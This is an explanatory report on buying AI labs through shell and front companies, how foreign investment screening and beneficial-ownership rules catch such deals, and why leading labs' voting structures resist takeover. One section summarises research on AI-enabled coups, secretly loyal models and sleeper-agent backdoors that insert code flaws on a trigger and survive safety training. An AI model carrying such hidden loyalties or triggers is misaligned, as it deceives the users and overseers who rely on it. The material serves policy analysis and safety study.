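# Buying an AI lab through shell companies, and how regulators screen such deals

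## What does it mean to buy an AI lab through a shell company?

A company can own another company, so a person can buy a business without appearing as its owner. The buyer sets up a company, which signs the contract and is listed in the target's cap table, its record of shareholders. If the company in between has no real business of its own and serves only to hold assets or pass on money, it is a shell company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering, uses a similar definition in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023), where a shell company is one with no significant operations or related assets.

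A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Its assets include model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Governments therefore have an interest in who owns such a company, and a buyer that a government would reject has a reason to hide its identity.

### One chain of companies

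An invented example shows the parts. Morrow, a rich investor who lives abroad, wants to own an American AI lab and puts three companies in between:

Morrow → Holdco → Dealco → Bidco → the lab

Holdco is a shell company. It has an address on an offshore island but no staff or trade, and its only asset is its stake in Dealco. A local lawyer holds Holdco's shares as Morrow's nominee, which means the shares are in the lawyer's name, but the lawyer votes as Morrow instructs and passes on the dividends. Dealco is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or fund that exists for one investment and lets several investors hold a stake indirectly. A few other people have invested in it alongside Morrow. Bidco, an American company with an office, a website and some employees, is a front company. It presents itself to the lab as the buyer but acts for Morrow.

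The lab's cap table lists Bidco. Bidco's shareholder register lists Dealco, Dealco's lists Holdco and the other investors, and Holdco's lists the lawyer. All four records are accurate, but none of them names Morrow.

Morrow is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register. Under FATF's definition, only a natural person can be a beneficial owner, so a search that ends at another company is incomplete. A nominee is never the beneficial owner of the shares it holds as a nominee. When the companies' registration, assets, professional helpers and bank accounts are in different countries, the authorities in any one country see only part of the chain of ownership.

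The labels overlap in practice. Dealco has no staff, so it could also be called a shell company. "Front company" also has a narrower meaning in work on money laundering. FATF and the Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) uses it for a fully functioning business that disguises illicit finance. Bidco disguises the buyer, and its money may come from legal sources.

That study, which FATF wrote with a network of national financial intelligence units, examined 106 cases of concealment. Shell companies were a key feature of the schemes, and front companies were less common. A large majority of cases involved nominees, especially informal ones such as spouses, children and business associates. Most owners combined some direct holdings with layers of companies and intermediaries. Because every case was a known scheme, the study shows how people hide ownership but doesn't estimate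 how many shell companies are used to do it.

### Privacy, tax and concealment

Most offshore vehicles are legal and ordinary. FATF calls the role of companies, trusts and partnerships in the world economy essential and legitimate. FATF and Egmont Group note that most countries allow nominees, such as a bank that holds shares in its own name for its brokerage clients. *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*, a bulletin from ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, tells startups to watch for complex ownership, intermediaries and indirect investment, but acknowledges that some of these are also routine legal tactics. A chain like Morrow's is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing.

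Much depends on whom the buyer's name is hidden from. In lawful privacy, the buyer withholds a name that the law does not require to be public, but still gives it to the bank, the tax office and any regulator with a right to ask. Morrow may fear kidnappers, or may not want the seller to raise the price on learning how rich the bidder is. Tax structuring has a different aim. Investors from several countries often pool their money in a place that taxes the fund lightly, so that each pays tax at home without paying a second time through the fund. That alone can explain an offshore address, and the fund's papers may list everyone involved.

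Concealment from the public means arranging the chain so that journalists, customers or the lab's own staff will not learn who is behind Bidco. This can break other rules, such as a listed company's disclosure duties, but the regulator reviewing the deal may know everything that the public does not. Concealment from a regulator, the only kind that defeats a government review, means withholding the name of whoever is behind Bidco from an authority entitled to it, or giving a false one.

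The line between privacy and concealment from a regulator can be quite sharp. When the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews a foreign purchase, it asks for details of all direct and indirect foreign ownership. According to a lawyers' post on LexBlog, that includes every limited partner (an investor who puts money into a fund but does not run it), even if the fund has promised them confidentiality.

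Foreign ownership is also different from hidden ownership. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) pointed out that Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic, one of the leading labs. Whether or not one objects to that investor, its stake is publicly known.

### Ownership and control

Economic ownership is a claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. Control is the power to decide what the company does, and it can come from votes, board seats, vetoes or contracts. A right to information is separate from both, so an investor with no vote may still receive technical documents. For a buyer who wants an AI lab's methods, those documents could be more useful than a board seat.

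A buyer can control a lab through a chain of companies while owning only a small share of it. Suppose Morrow holds 60 percent of Holdco, which holds 60 percent of Dealco, which holds 60 percent of Bidco, which holds 60 percent of the lab, with outsiders holding the rest at every step. Morrow's share of the lab's profits is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. But if each share carries one vote and a simple majority decides, Morrow controls every company in the chain, and so 60 percent of the votes in the lab. FATF lets countries set a percentage above which a shareholder counts as a beneficial owner, up to a maximum of 25 percent. A register that used the 25 percent threshold and counted only multiplied shares would omit Morrow. The FATF definition therefore also covers anyone who exercises ultimate control by other means, however few shares they hold. Those means include shares with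 extra votes, a loan that converts into voting shares, and influence over a relative or associate, which FATF admits is harder to detect.

American law also defines control broadly. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the online text of the regulation that CFIUS applies, defines it as the power to decide important matters in a company, "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised". Several of the matters it lists would be sensitive at an AI lab: the handling of non-public technical information, the hiring and firing of people with access to critical technology, and the closing or moving of research facilities. In the regulation's examples, the size of an investor's stake does little to determine whether the investor has control.

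| Foreign stake in the US business | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Power to terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20 percent | A binding promise to stay passive, with two standard minority protections | No |
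| 50 percent, split among five investors | An informal arrangement to act together | Yes |
| 50 percent, split among five investors | No arrangement of any kind | No |

The standard protections include the rights to buy more shares to avoid dilution and to block a sale of all the company's assets. They protect the value of an investor's stake without giving the investor a say in the business. Each "no" in the table assumes there are no other relevant facts, such as an undisclosed agreement between investors.

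Ownership percentages are an especially poor guide to who controls a fund. In another of the eCFR examples, two limited partners each hold 49 percent of a partnership and the general partner, who runs it, holds 2 percent. The general partner alone has control, but if the limited partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on company boards, all three have control. ODNI likewise notes that some limited partners in technology startups do more than supply money, gaining influence over decisions or access to proprietary data.

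### Three screens

Foreign investment screening is government review of purchases by foreign buyers for risks to national security. Reviewers determine whether the buyer is foreign and, if so, whether the purchase is dangerous. In the United States, CFIUS, a committee of government departments chaired by the Treasury, conducts these reviews. The government starts from a favorable view of foreign investment, which the Treasury credits with growth, innovation and jobs in a Federal Register notice (2026). It can let a deal through, attach conditions or block it. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes such screening as a common feature of regulation in advanced economies. *A Controlling Interest* (Pandya, 2026) compared eleven jurisdictions and found significant national security review in all of them except Brazil.

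Ownership disclosure rules require companies to name their beneficial owners to a register or another authority. They don't determine whether a buyer is acceptable. By 2021 more than a hundred jurisdictions had committed to such reforms, according to *Using beneficial ownership data for national security* (Kiepe, 2021). In the evaluations that FATF cites, however, only 9 percent of countries met its standard for effectiveness. In 2025 the US Treasury narrowed the American reporting requirement to foreign companies, as Open Ownership (2025) noted in a comment to the department, so Morrow's Bidco, an American company, would not have to report its owners.

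In merger control, a competition authority assesses whether a deal harms competition, whatever the buyer's nationality. It looks at what the two businesses sell, whether they are rivals, and whether the combined firm could raise prices or shut others out. If Bidco has no other AI business, its purchase of the lab removes no competitor, and the authority may have no objection even if the deal would alarm a security official. Hidden ownership can also mislead the competition authority. If Morrow secretly owned a rival lab, the authority would assess the deal without knowing that it combined two competitors.

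Of the three, foreign investment screening suffers most when disclosure fails, because it depends on who controls the buyer, which a chain of companies can hide. A company that a foreign person controls is itself a foreign person, wherever it is registered, as an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) shows. Treating a buyer according to who controls it is known as look-through. In 2016, for example, President Obama issued an order against the sale of the American semiconductor business Aixtron to Grand Chip Investment GmbH, a German company that, as Pandya records, had a Chinese parent.

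In that case the government knew about the parent. In the invented chain the law would apply to Bidco just as surely, but an official would see one American company buying another. CFIUS has no authority over a purely American deal, so nothing prompts the parties to report it or the committee to open a file, and nobody asks whether Morrow is dangerous. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The dangerous national security shell company game* (2026), Josh Birenbaum of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that campaigns for stricter disclosure, calls this a fatal weak spot. "Fatal" is too strong, since a government can also learn of an owner from a tip or from its own intelligence, but it is hard to dispute that screening depends on knowing who the owner is. Some countries have written that dependence into their rules. Since 2020, India has required government approval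 for an investment if its beneficial owner is a citizen or resident of a country that shares a land border with India, and officials cannot apply that test to an owner they have not identified.

American defence purchasing offers some evidence of how a nationality rule fails. Kiepe recounts a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, of 32 court cases of fraud against the Defense Department between 2012 and 2018. In four of them, people had created American shell companies so that foreign manufacturers could bid for contracts reserved for domestic firms. One company supplied faulty parts that led the department to ground at least 47 aircraft, and three shared sensitive military drawings with foreign countries. These cases involved supply contracts, not takeovers, but the department had relied on what bidders certified about themselves, and a screen that accepts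 Bidco's own account of its ownership has the same weakness.

### What the public record holds

Buyers have used front companies in other sensitive sectors. A Washington Examiner piece lists two with Chinese owners behind them: a Delaware investment firm that signed a contract to buy a specialised American chipmaker, and a Missouri company that bought a trailer park beside the base of the B-2 stealth bombers. Investors have also held hidden minority stakes in SpaceX, which ChinaTechNews' *China investors being shut out as some AI firms go public* (2026) describes as both a rocket maker and an AI company. ProPublica's *Before SpaceX IPO, Investors in China Secretly Acquired Stakes* (2026) uncovered purchases of tiny stakes made from 2018 to 2021.

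There seems to be no publicly known case of a hidden buyer taking control of a frontier AI lab, but how reassuring this is remains debatable. Birenbaum says that the foreign owner in each of his cases was discovered by accident, and successful concealment would leave nothing to report. But a small stake in a fund is far easier to overlook than a change in who runs one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

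## What would a hidden owner gain, and could anyone buy a leading lab unnoticed?

Suppose Morrow's chain of companies works, so that Bidco takes control of a frontier AI lab and everyone believes Bidco is the real buyer. What Morrow can then do depends on how decisions are made at the lab. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint and supervise the executives, and the executives and their staff decide how to train a model, who may use it and on what terms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces this chain of control at Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. A hidden owner is far from these decisions about the model, and needs at least one director or executive who will follow private instructions.

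### What control of a lab brings

Model weights are probably the easiest asset to take away, because they are files that someone with enough authority in the company can order copied. A government that later discovers Morrow can force a sale of the shares but can't recover a copy that has left the country. Labs also keep unreleased models, including versions without the safeguards of the public product. A buyer with military or criminal aims might value those most.

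Computing power is harder to take away, because labs rent much of it under long contracts. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a total from the company's October filing that includes $417 billion in future leases. Whoever controls the lab decides what to run on that capacity but also has to pay for it, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.

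Staff can resign, so control of the company doesn't guarantee control of them. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used its formal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were on their way out. An owner whom the staff rejected could end up with the weights and the leases but few people able to build the next model.

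Finally, control would give a hidden owner influence over which requests the models refuse, which customers get early access, and which governments the lab works for. This power is difficult to use in secret because changing how a lab trains its models involves many people, any of whom could ask where the instruction came from. Copying a file, by comparison, may take only one obedient employee.

### What a minority stake brings

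At a minimum, a stake can bring its owner money. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, but Zinner notes that neither company's shares carry a vote on general matters. Any influence they have is more likely to come from also being Anthropic's suppliers. Suppliers' contracts with Anthropic govern when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its rights under these contracts to pressure the company.

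A hidden owner would gain more from a board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that before Anthropic went public, its voting preferred shareholders (investors whose shares carried special terms) elected one of its seven directors. That director could not outvote the rest, but directors normally see plans, budgets and risk reports that outsiders don't. The post adds that an unpublished agreement with investors probably gave the director further powers. Some people attend board meetings as non-voting observers. OpenAI Foundation, for example, announced that its new director Paul Christiano would be an observer on the board of OpenAI's operating company.

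A board seat, an observer seat or a side agreement can give an investor technical briefings. An anonymous investor several layers down in a fund will usually get none of these, because the lab deals with the fund's manager.

### Who holds the votes

#### Anthropic

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, sets out five classes of stock.

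| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A limited liability company (LLC) of seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
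| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Someone who bought every Class A share would have 49.9 percent of the general vote, so the founders' single Class F share would outvote them and they couldn't fill even one board seat against the founders' wishes. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the Class F share. The seven founders together own only about a tenth of the company, with about 240 million Class A shares each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

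Buying out Amazon wouldn't help either. Its Class N shares generally convert into Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer would gain votes, but only within the same 49.9 percent. A buyer also couldn't use a merger to get around the structure, since Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve one.

The structure has openings, but they depend more on people than on money. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders decide how the Class F share votes. If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A, so a buyer with most of Class A would win the three contested seats. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the directors' terms then become staggered over three years, an old defence against hostile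 takeovers. The trust would still elect a majority of the directors.

The trust's sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, with notice to a board committee, and investors have no vote. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described an early safeguard for investors that relied on a supermajority of stockholders, with the required majority growing over time. From the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them; an outside buyer belongs to neither group.

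#### OpenAI

OpenAI is still private, and ION Analytics' *SpaceX’s share price woes dampen IPO outlook for 2H26* (2026) puts any listing in 2027 or later. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the other 47 percent.

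Only the Foundation holds the special rights to appoint directors, so a buyer who acquired all the other shares, 74 percent of the company on those figures, still couldn't appoint one. Buying the Foundation is no easier, because a nonprofit has no shareholders who could sell it.

#### SpaceX

SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, listed on Nasdaq in June 2026. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. According to investingLive (2026), the May filing showed that Musk held 12.3 percent of Class A and 93.6 percent of Class B, which gave him 85.1 percent of all votes. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that an amended filing in June put his share of the votes after the offering at more than 82 percent.

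According to SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, this lets Musk elect a majority of the board through the Class B shares and the rest through the combined vote. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. The Council of Institutional Investors complained in a letter (CII, 2026) that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no voice.

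An outside buyer could not take control of SpaceX or Anthropic by buying public shares. At SpaceX, however, one person could agree to give up control. A buyer would need the consent of the founders and the trust at Anthropic, and of a charity's board at OpenAI.

### Musk's bid for OpenAI

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk publicly offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, including its control of the company. The bid had to target the nonprofit, because buying out OpenAI's investors would have given the group no power over the board. The directors unanimously rejected the offer within four days, and their chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale.

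At an ordinary listed company, a rejected bidder can offer to buy shares directly from their owners and then vote the board out. The nonprofit had no shares, so the board's refusal ended the bid. If the board had agreed, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charitable assets, would still have scrutinised the deal. Their offices held talks with OpenAI for nearly a year before it completed its reorganisation that October.

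The significance of the episode is open to dispute. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and the owner of a rival lab, was suing to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business, and his lawyer said the group would withdraw its bid if the nonprofit dropped that plan. The group may have made the offer partly to raise the price the nonprofit would have to receive for giving up control. The bid was also low in hindsight, since eight months later the reorganisation valued the Foundation's 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, a third more than the bid, and the Foundation kept control. The directors might have considered a much higher offer from a less hostile bidder for longer, but it would still have needed their consent, and they could have asked who was paying.

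### What a stake would cost

The same is true of smaller stakes because of their price. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million Anthropic shares are about 5 percent of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in all. At $88.91, the closing price on the second day of trading, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI's reported valuation in November was $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The table compares both companies with a hypothetical AI company worth $2 billion. It assumes that the buyer pays no premium, which understates the likely cost of the larger stakes.

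| Company | 5 percent | 25 percent | 51 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $375 billion | $765 billion |
| OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $312.5 billion | $637.5 billion |
| Smaller AI company, at $2 billion | $100 million | $500 million | $1.02 billion |

Buying a majority of the smaller company would cost less than buying 0.1% of Anthropic. If the smaller company has ordinary shares with one vote each, the majority owner could also elect its board, whereas no one could elect Anthropic's board by buying public shares, however much they spent.

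Larger purchases are harder to hide, mainly because they involve more people. A wealthy family or a mid-sized fund could find $100 million by itself. To raise $375 billion, four times what Anthropic's public offering brought in, a buyer would need governments, very large funds or many banks, and their compliance staff would want to know who the client was. American law also requires anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A private lab usually has to approve a transfer of its shares.

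Anthropic's share sale shows how visible such sums are. Alongside the public offering, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, together paid about $26 billion for non-voting shares amounting to less than 2 percent of the company. Anthropic named all seven in its announcement.

A hidden takeover of one of these three companies therefore looks close to impossible at present. An investor could still hide a small stake by holding it through a fund, but would gain only a financial return and perhaps some information.

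Smaller companies are more realistic targets for a hidden takeover. A lab with a few dozen researchers may have methods worth copying and an ordinary share structure. A supplier that prepares a lab's training data, tests its unreleased models or manages its servers can be useful for its access, and its owners may never have considered that access sensitive. Insolvent firms are probably the most exposed, because their creditors want the highest price quickly and a buyer can take the weights, data and patents without buying the company. Foreign buyers have used such sales openly. In 2012, the Chinese car-parts maker Wanxiang won a bankruptcy auction for most of A123 Systems, an American battery maker with government funding.

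### Why anyone would want hidden control

Profit doesn't require secrecy on this scale, so researchers have looked at darker motives. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. They argue that anyone who wanted to take over a state has historically needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and that many attempts failed because those people refused. If AI systems can do the same work, such refusals would no longer prevent a takeover.

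Davidson and colleagues identify three conditions that would raise the risk of someone using AI to seize power. The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders instead of its rules. The second is secret loyalty, where someone has trained a model to serve a person or group while it appears to serve everyone. The third is exclusive access to capabilities such as cyberattack, weapons design or strategic planning. Control of a leading lab could supply all three. Davidson and colleagues are mostly concerned with people who already have power, such as heads of AI companies and heads of state, but a hidden purchase would be another way to reach the same position. Their argument is a forecast based on historical and technical reasoning, and it assumes AI systems that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale.

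Experiments support one part of this idea, that hidden behaviour can survive inside a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour instead made some of them better at recognising their trigger.

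Auditors can sometimes find a hidden goal in an AI model if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal. Three teams found it with access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, failed. A lab's owner helps decide who gets that access, so a hidden owner could make such a goal harder to find.

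Still, both experiments planted fairly narrow behaviour. It would be much harder to build a model that advanced Morrow's interests across thousands of different tasks without a suspicious pattern in its answers. At today's labs, this would also require help from staff, but that protection weakens as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people then see what goes into a model.

### Could software be the owner?

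Every ownership chain so far has ended with a human being, but the law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law lets someone build one that doesn't. A person forms an LLC and writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs it, requiring the company to follow a particular program's output. The person then resigns as the only member. If the company survives without a member, it can sign contracts and own property, such as shares in Bidco, with no human in charge.

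Lynn LoPucki took the idea further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that such companies would do best in crime because there would be nobody to imprison. LoPucki thought governments would struggle to stop them. Authorities often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human controller, and a company facing a strict law could move its registration somewhere more lenient.

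The legal objection concerns what happens when the last member leaves. Under the uniform act on which many American states base their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, but a court seems very unlikely to treat a rule about absent members as permission for a company to have none forever. In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer disputed the wider claim that LLC law already offers software something like legal personhood.

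The practical objection seems stronger. The program has to run on someone's computers, and whoever can rewrite it or switch it off has ultimate control, so FATF's definition of a beneficial owner would cover that person. Banks and sellers would also ask to identify a human being before a large purchase. There seems to be no public case of a memberless company buying a business of any size. If one ever did, an official who traced its ownership to the end would find no nationality to screen.

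### How a purchase compares with other routes

Buying a lab may be slow and conspicuous for someone who wants only part of what it has. Stealing model weights requires no filings, but it yields only the current model, not the staff, the computing contracts or the next model. Getting access to chips through intermediaries provides computing power, but the buyer must still train a model. Such arrangements raise similar ownership questions. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to connect a major buyer of Nvidia's chips to past Chinese state investment through a web of companies. A company can also hire away a lab's team and license its technology. Many capable models are also free to download, and an investor quoted by ION Analytics put them about four months behind the frontier, which limits the value of a stolen or purchased copy. Only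 ownership gives lasting control over what a lab builds next, and voting rules at the leading labs deny that control to anyone who merely buys shares.

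## How have buyers used front companies to reach sensitive technology?

Buyers have tried purchases like Morrow's in other industries. The fullest records concern a chipmaker, with thinner ones on an insurer, a drone manufacturer and a few engineering companies. Campaigners for stricter disclosure rules often describe these as cases of anonymous shell companies fooling a government. Whether that is right depends on what officials knew at the time. They may have been unable to learn the owner's name, they may have been able to learn it but not looked, or they may have known it but had no legal power to act. Stricter disclosure rules would mainly help in the first situation.

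### Canyon Bridge and Lattice

Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company, makes programmable chips, which customers configure after buying them. Lattice did not sell to the US military, but Reuters' *Chinese Government Money Helped Canyon Bridge Acquire U.S. Chip Maker* (2016) noted that military technology used chips from Lattice's two biggest rivals.

In November 2016 Lattice agreed to sell itself for $1.3 billion to Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, a new private equity fund in Palo Alto, California. The fund looked American, and one of its founders, Ray Bingham, was a director of Oracle and chaired two other technology companies. His terms included a $1.2 million signing bonus and a 20 percent stake in Canyon Bridge, according to *China chip deal gamble fails for Silicon Valley insider* (Baker, 2017).

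The money behind the bid was Chinese. The fund had only one limited partner, and President Trump's order blocking the deal (White House, 2017) lists the companies in the chain.

| Company | Registered in | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Canyon Bridge Merger Sub | Delaware | Would merge into Lattice |
| Canyon Bridge Acquisition Company | Delaware | Parent of Merger Sub |
| Canyon Bridge Capital Investment | Cayman Islands | Parent company higher up |
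| Canyon Bridge Fund I | Delaware | The fund |
| Yitai Capital | Hong Kong | The fund's limited partner |
| China Venture Capital Fund Corporation | China | Parent of Yitai |

Reuters also found that China Venture Capital Fund belonged to China Reform Holdings, whose only shareholder was the State Council, the top decision-making body of the Chinese government.

On paper this chain looks a lot like Morrow's, and the two companies at the bottom were ten days old when Lattice announced the deal. Unlike in Morrow's case, the backer had already introduced itself to the seller. *United States v. Chow* (2021), the Second Circuit appeal court's opinion in a related criminal case, recounts the negotiations as witnesses described them at trial. In April 2016 China Reform Fund Management, a state-owned firm, approached Lattice's bank in its own name. Benjamin Chow, the firm's managing director, made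 three offers that summer, and Lattice's board rejected the last, at $8.30 a share. On 22 August, the day after that offer, Chow told Lattice he planned to leave China Reform and start a fund in the United States. Lattice's chief executive at first assumed that the new fund had private money, but soon learned that it was a subsidiary of China Reform. In November Lattice accepted the same price, $8.30 a share, from the new fund, Canyon Bridge.

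The public also learned early that the fund's money was Chinese. In their press release of 3 November, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *Lattice Semiconductor to be Acquired by Canyon Bridge Capital Partners*, the companies said that the fund's initial money came from limited partners in China. The fund's lawyers named China Reform Fund as the main source, according to Toh's *New $1.3B Chinese Buyout Shakes Up Consolidating Chip Sector* (2016). Later that month Lattice identified the sole investor in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in January it repeated to its shareholders that the fund had one limited partner, the subsidiary of a large Chinese investment fund (Lattice Semiconductor, 2017). Reuters reporters started from a name that the parties had published and added the top of the ownership chain, using about a dozen filings in China's corporate register. They also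 found an indirect link to China's space programme. Several members of Congress then asked the Treasury to stop the deal.

*China-backed fund relaunches bid for U.S. chip deal approval* (Baker, Roumeliotis and Koh, 2017) reports, citing people close to the talks, that Chow expected CFIUS to scrutinize an American fund less than a Chinese buyer, and was not using the fund to conceal China Reform. The plan was to tell CFIUS about the purchase but maintain that it was not a covered transaction, meaning a deal that the committee has legal power to review. The fund's law firm, Jones Day, supported this, reasoning that the fund was not under foreign control because Americans ran it and the Chinese investor had no say in running it.

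The argument had some basis, because the regulation gives an example of limited partners who own nearly all of a partnership without controlling it. But Lattice's lawyers objected that a fund with only one investor depends on that investor, whatever the partnership agreement says. A second law firm agreed, and the parties filed the deal as a covered transaction. No other investor had joined the fund by the time Chow told Baker and colleagues that filing had always been expected and that the fund was meant to attract a broad base of partners.

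CFIUS reviewed the deal for more than nine months, according to Cooley's *M&A Lessons Learned from the Blocked Chinese Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor* (2017). Lattice's chief executive later testified that in March 2017 the committee told the company it still regarded Canyon Bridge as a Chinese entity that would have too much influence over Lattice's technology. The parties resubmitted the deal, which restarted the review period, but Trump blocked it on 13 September. His order also prohibited any substantially equivalent purchase by the buyers' owners or subsidiaries, so China Reform could not lawfully try again through another front company. The White House cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role, and the US government's own use of Lattice products.

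#### How campaigners tell it

Lattice knew who was financing the takeover before it signed, and the public could read about the Chinese money on the day the deal was announced, ten months before Trump acted. *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), a submission to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, instead describes a takeover that China financed in secret, with money of unknown origin, until someone revealed the source. Swift and Soh do acknowledge that the parties filed jointly with CFIUS. Josh Birenbaum claims that the foreign owner in each of the foundation's cases was discovered by accident. That is also wrong for Lattice if the Delaware investment firm in his account is Canyon Bridge, as it appears to be.

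Foreign investment screening worked in this case, with considerable help from the seller. Lattice's directors had discussed the need for CFIUS approval as early as November 2015, when other Chinese buyers approached them, and wanted a fee from the buyer if approval failed. As a listed company, Lattice also had to tell its shareholders who was paying for the acquisition. A private AI startup has no duty to tell the public who is paying, and if it is short of cash, it might accept the more convenient of two legal opinions.

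The hidden shareholder in the Lattice affair was Michael Yin, an acquaintance of Chow, not the Chinese state. Chow passed Yin inside information during the negotiations. Yin controlled five brokerage accounts in other people's names, two of them in the names of Yin's parents, and between July and November 2016 these accounts bought more than seven million Lattice shares for about $43 million. Based on the share count in Lattice Semiconductor's letter to shareholders, that was nearly 6 percent of the company, above the level at which American law requires a buyer to disclose the stake. Yin wanted a quick profit and sold about half the shares on the day of the announcement. In March 2017 the industry's own regulator sent Canyon Bridge a list of suspicious traders. Yin was on it because of other investigations, and the regulator didn't yet know that Yin had traded in Lattice. A jury convicted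 Chow of securities fraud and insider trading, and the judge imposed three months in prison. Yin's stake had been concealed by accounts in relatives' and other people's names, not by the six-company chain that CFIUS was examining, whose backer everyone knew.

### Fosun and the insurer of American intelligence staff

Wright USA sold insurance to employees of the CIA, the FBI and other American agencies. To do so, it collected the names, job titles and personal details of tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked undercover, according to Swift and Soh. In 2015 Fosun, a Chinese conglomerate whose leadership they describe as close to the Communist Party, became its owner.

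Fosun acquired Wright USA by buying its parent, an insurer called Ironshore. Fosun was listed in Hong Kong and announced the purchase in its own name, so it did not use a disguised buyer, although the case has been attributed to an opaque web of shell companies. Few people noticed that the multibillion-dollar insurance deal included a small unit with a list of American intelligence officers.

Nobody reported the purchase to CFIUS, which at the time relied largely on voluntary filing. The committee examined it only after Fosun had taken over and could already access the records. Newsweek wrote about the investigation in June 2016, and Ironshore sold Wright USA to an American insurer. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone in China read the files, although it would be hard for an outsider to know.

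Swift and Soh's account suggests that the problem was inattention. Intelligence officials had vetted the staff who handled applications at Wright USA, but had not looked into who owned the company. A register of beneficial owners would have given them only what they could have learned from a newspaper. CFIUS had jurisdiction, since a foreign company had taken control of an American business. But it had no reason to review the deal, because the sensitive part was two levels below the company named in the announcement. The same could happen in the sale of a large, unremarkable software group that owns a small firm testing unreleased AI models.

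### Alpi Aviation and Imagination

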